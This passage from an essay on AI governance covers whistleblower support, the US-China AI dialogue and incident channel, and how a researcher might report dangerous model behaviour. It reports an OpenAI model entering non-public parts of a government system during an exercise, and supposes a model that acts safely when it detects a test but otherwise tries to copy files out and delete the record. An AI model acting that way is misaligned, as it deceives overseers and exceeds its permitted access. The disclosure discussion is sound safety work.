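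An employee who visits a whistleblower group's website on a work computer may reveal the plan to make contact to their employer before sending anything. Many newspapers accept documents through SecureDrop, an open-source system that hides a source's internet address but cannot hide identifying details in the documents themselves.

Coworkers who help a whistleblower also need protection. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect someone who assists an official investigation, but Gitau et al. recommend that it also cover someone who helps a coworker make a disclosure. A support group could also refer employees whose visas depend on the company to an immigration lawyer.

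Outsiders can offer this kind of help mostly in democracies, where lawyers can challenge an employer and newspapers can publish the result. A foreign group that invited employees in Shanghai to send it confidential files could expose them to prosecution for supplying secrets abroad. China blocks the Tor network that SecureDrop relies on, and police can examine a suspect's phone. Encryption may hide the contents of a message, but finding the software could itself make police suspicious. A foreign group may help these employees more by publishing general information about local law than by asking them for evidence.

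### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sheehan, the Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and a party commission on foreign affairs. The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and, as far as Sheehan knew, the Commerce Department.

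Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounted that China's diplomats for North America led its side of the 2024 AI talks with the United States, which included familiar disputes about American chip restrictions and alleged Chinese misuse of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the American government changed. Asia Society attributed this mainly to a lack of people with both technical knowledge and authority over advanced models.

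| Date | Step in the new talks |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a new dialogue |
| 20 September | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes an alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
| 25–26 September | Both governments announce a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

Bessent kept chip export controls out of the September proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The AI talks took place during wider trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. This put AI on the agenda of powerful officials, but it also meant that a dispute over tariffs could delay the AI talks.

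The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, though the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred term for AI, and China called them the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both statements, which promised another exchange in or by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the November deadline.

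Bessent leads the work on the American side. His usual Chinese counterpart in economic talks is Vice Premier He Lifeng, a Politburo member whom Sheehan considered the most logical person to deal with Bessent. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct way to report serious incidents. But the Treasury has few AI specialists, and CAISI, which has many, cannot negotiate for the government.

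As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Three days later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders reached that agreement at their own meeting, and it does not show that the incident channel works. No public record shows an alert passing through the channel, although both governments would probably keep any alert secret.

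A fast channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model entered a Chinese ministry's network in the same way, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warned of such misunderstandings because the United States and China have no shared rules for when to send a warning or how to respond to one.

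A hotline between governments can only be as fast as the reports that supply it. A company must first notice a break-in and tell its own government, and officials must then decide whether it is serious enough to tell the other side. A hotline would not have shortened the eight days that OpenAI took to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. California's 15-day reporting deadline would be far too slow for an attack in progress.

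Outsiders can help with the missing definitions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's security research centre proposed a shared vocabulary, exchanges on testing and exercises with imaginary AI incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but warned that China would not accept rules written by the United States alone. Track 2 participants could draft an alert form, rehearse its use and give both governments the results.

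In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued such talks also serve American security by revealing China's progress and weaknesses. This argument may persuade Washington to continue the talks, but it could also make Chinese scientists more cautious about what they reveal. Semafor found a wider disagreement that did not follow party lines. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks if he could see the details, while others feared the talks could backfire.

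Sheehan expects the most important safety measures to come from each country's own decisions, while international talks mainly help governments share information about risks and methods. This aim is modest but more realistic than expecting a new hotline to slow AI development. Sharing information can also put insiders at risk, because if a Chinese alert reveals something that only one team knew, the company may look for the employee who first reported it.

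### Laws and the cost of foreign support

Since 2017, a foreign nonprofit that wants to work in mainland China has had to either register an office with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or run a temporary project with an approved Chinese partner. An unregistered group may not pay people there to carry out its activities, and no foreign nonprofit may fund political activity there. Foreign universities and scientific institutes can use separate rules for academic exchange, so they may be able to work with Chinese laboratories more easily than campaign groups can.

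China's counter-espionage law creates a more serious risk. Since July 2023 it has covered documents and data related to national security or interests, even if they are not state secrets. This could include a safety test that revealed a flaw in a model used by the government or a major network. A foreign researcher who asks a friend in Shanghai even for test logs may therefore be exposing the friend to a risk that neither of them can measure.

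American rules also limit cooperation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the developer Z.ai are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so an American may need a licence to send them controlled software or technical information. Published research is generally exempt, which is another reason to share a public test rather than private code. The rules can also change quickly. In June 2026 the department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which would have prevented many outside researchers from repeating a test on it until access returned in July.

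Foreign money can discredit a Chinese expert even when it is legal. Officials may wonder whether the expert would reach the same conclusion without it, and rivals may use it against the expert. Foreign praise can do the same. If an American newspaper calls a scientist China's leading critic of unsafe AI, officials may take this to mean that the scientist opposes the government. A foreign colleague can reduce this risk by asking the scientist first, citing published work and not crediting the scientist with a policy change.

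Contact between Western safety groups and Chinese scientists attracts suspicion on both sides. American critics have used such groups' links with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to argue that campaigns for state AI laws serve China's interests. Secrecy would make that accusation more convincing, so groups that work with Chinese scientists have good reason to publish their funding and the purpose of their meetings. They can still keep the names of vulnerable participants private.

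Being too deferential is also risky. In July 2026 the Human Rights Foundation warned that a lack of visible opposition to AI in China did not mean the public agreed, because the authorities had silenced independent groups, journalists and lawyers. It urged caution about any cooperation that ignored this repression (HRF, 2026). A foreign group that speaks only to approved experts will hear little from people whom Chinese AI systems monitor or censor. It can work with the approved experts on loss of control without presenting them as representatives of the Chinese public.

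### Whom to tell about a model that hides dangerous behaviour

Suppose an outside researcher has no contract with an AI developer and no confidential documents, but buys access to the developer's model and gives it the same task 400 times. In 200 runs, the instructions contain signs of a test, and the model behaves safely every time. In the other 200, there are no such signs, and in 30 of them (15%) the model tries to copy files to an outside server and delete the record.

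The researcher should first prepare a package that a stranger can check, containing the full instructions, code, transcripts, failed attempts and a recommended number of runs. If the problem appears in 15% of runs, someone who repeats the test only five times has a 44% chance of missing it (0.85⁵). With 30 runs, that chance is less than 1%.

For an outside researcher in the United States who finds a safety problem in a model, the best first contact is the developer's safety team. It can compare the finding with internal logs, test versions of the model that the public cannot use, and ask executives to restrict the model the same day. CAISI may be able to repeat the test, but it cannot order the developer to stop a release. The developer might try to bury the finding, so the researcher should set a date for informing CAISI and an independent evaluator such as METR, and for publishing the finding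 without details that would help attackers. An employee who set such a deadline would risk their job, but an outsider mainly risks losing access to the model, so the researcher should save the evidence before contacting the safety team.

For an outsider with a worrying test result, Singapore's AI safety institute is a better first contact than a Singaporean minister or newspaper. Its staff can repeat the test and pass the result to Singapore's regulator or to British and American testers. The institute cannot control how a foreign developer trains its models, but its confirmation would make the warning harder to ignore.

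For China, the researcher should start with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, preferably through a Chinese co-author or Concordia AI, which has worked with the laboratory on a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory has already tested models for self-copying, and its director helps write national standards, so a confirmed result could reach the internet regulator through that work. Sheehan considers that regulator the best Chinese counterpart on mandatory testing, but it has little experience of discussing technical questions with foreign officials and could easily ignore a stranger's email.

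The researcher should check American export rules, send only material that is safe to publish, and let the laboratory decide whom to tell in the government. They should not ask the laboratory's staff for company logs or an account of what officials said. If the laboratory confirms the result and a regulator acts on it, the researcher may never learn the regulator's reasons, and should not announce a success if doing so could get the Chinese scientists into trouble.
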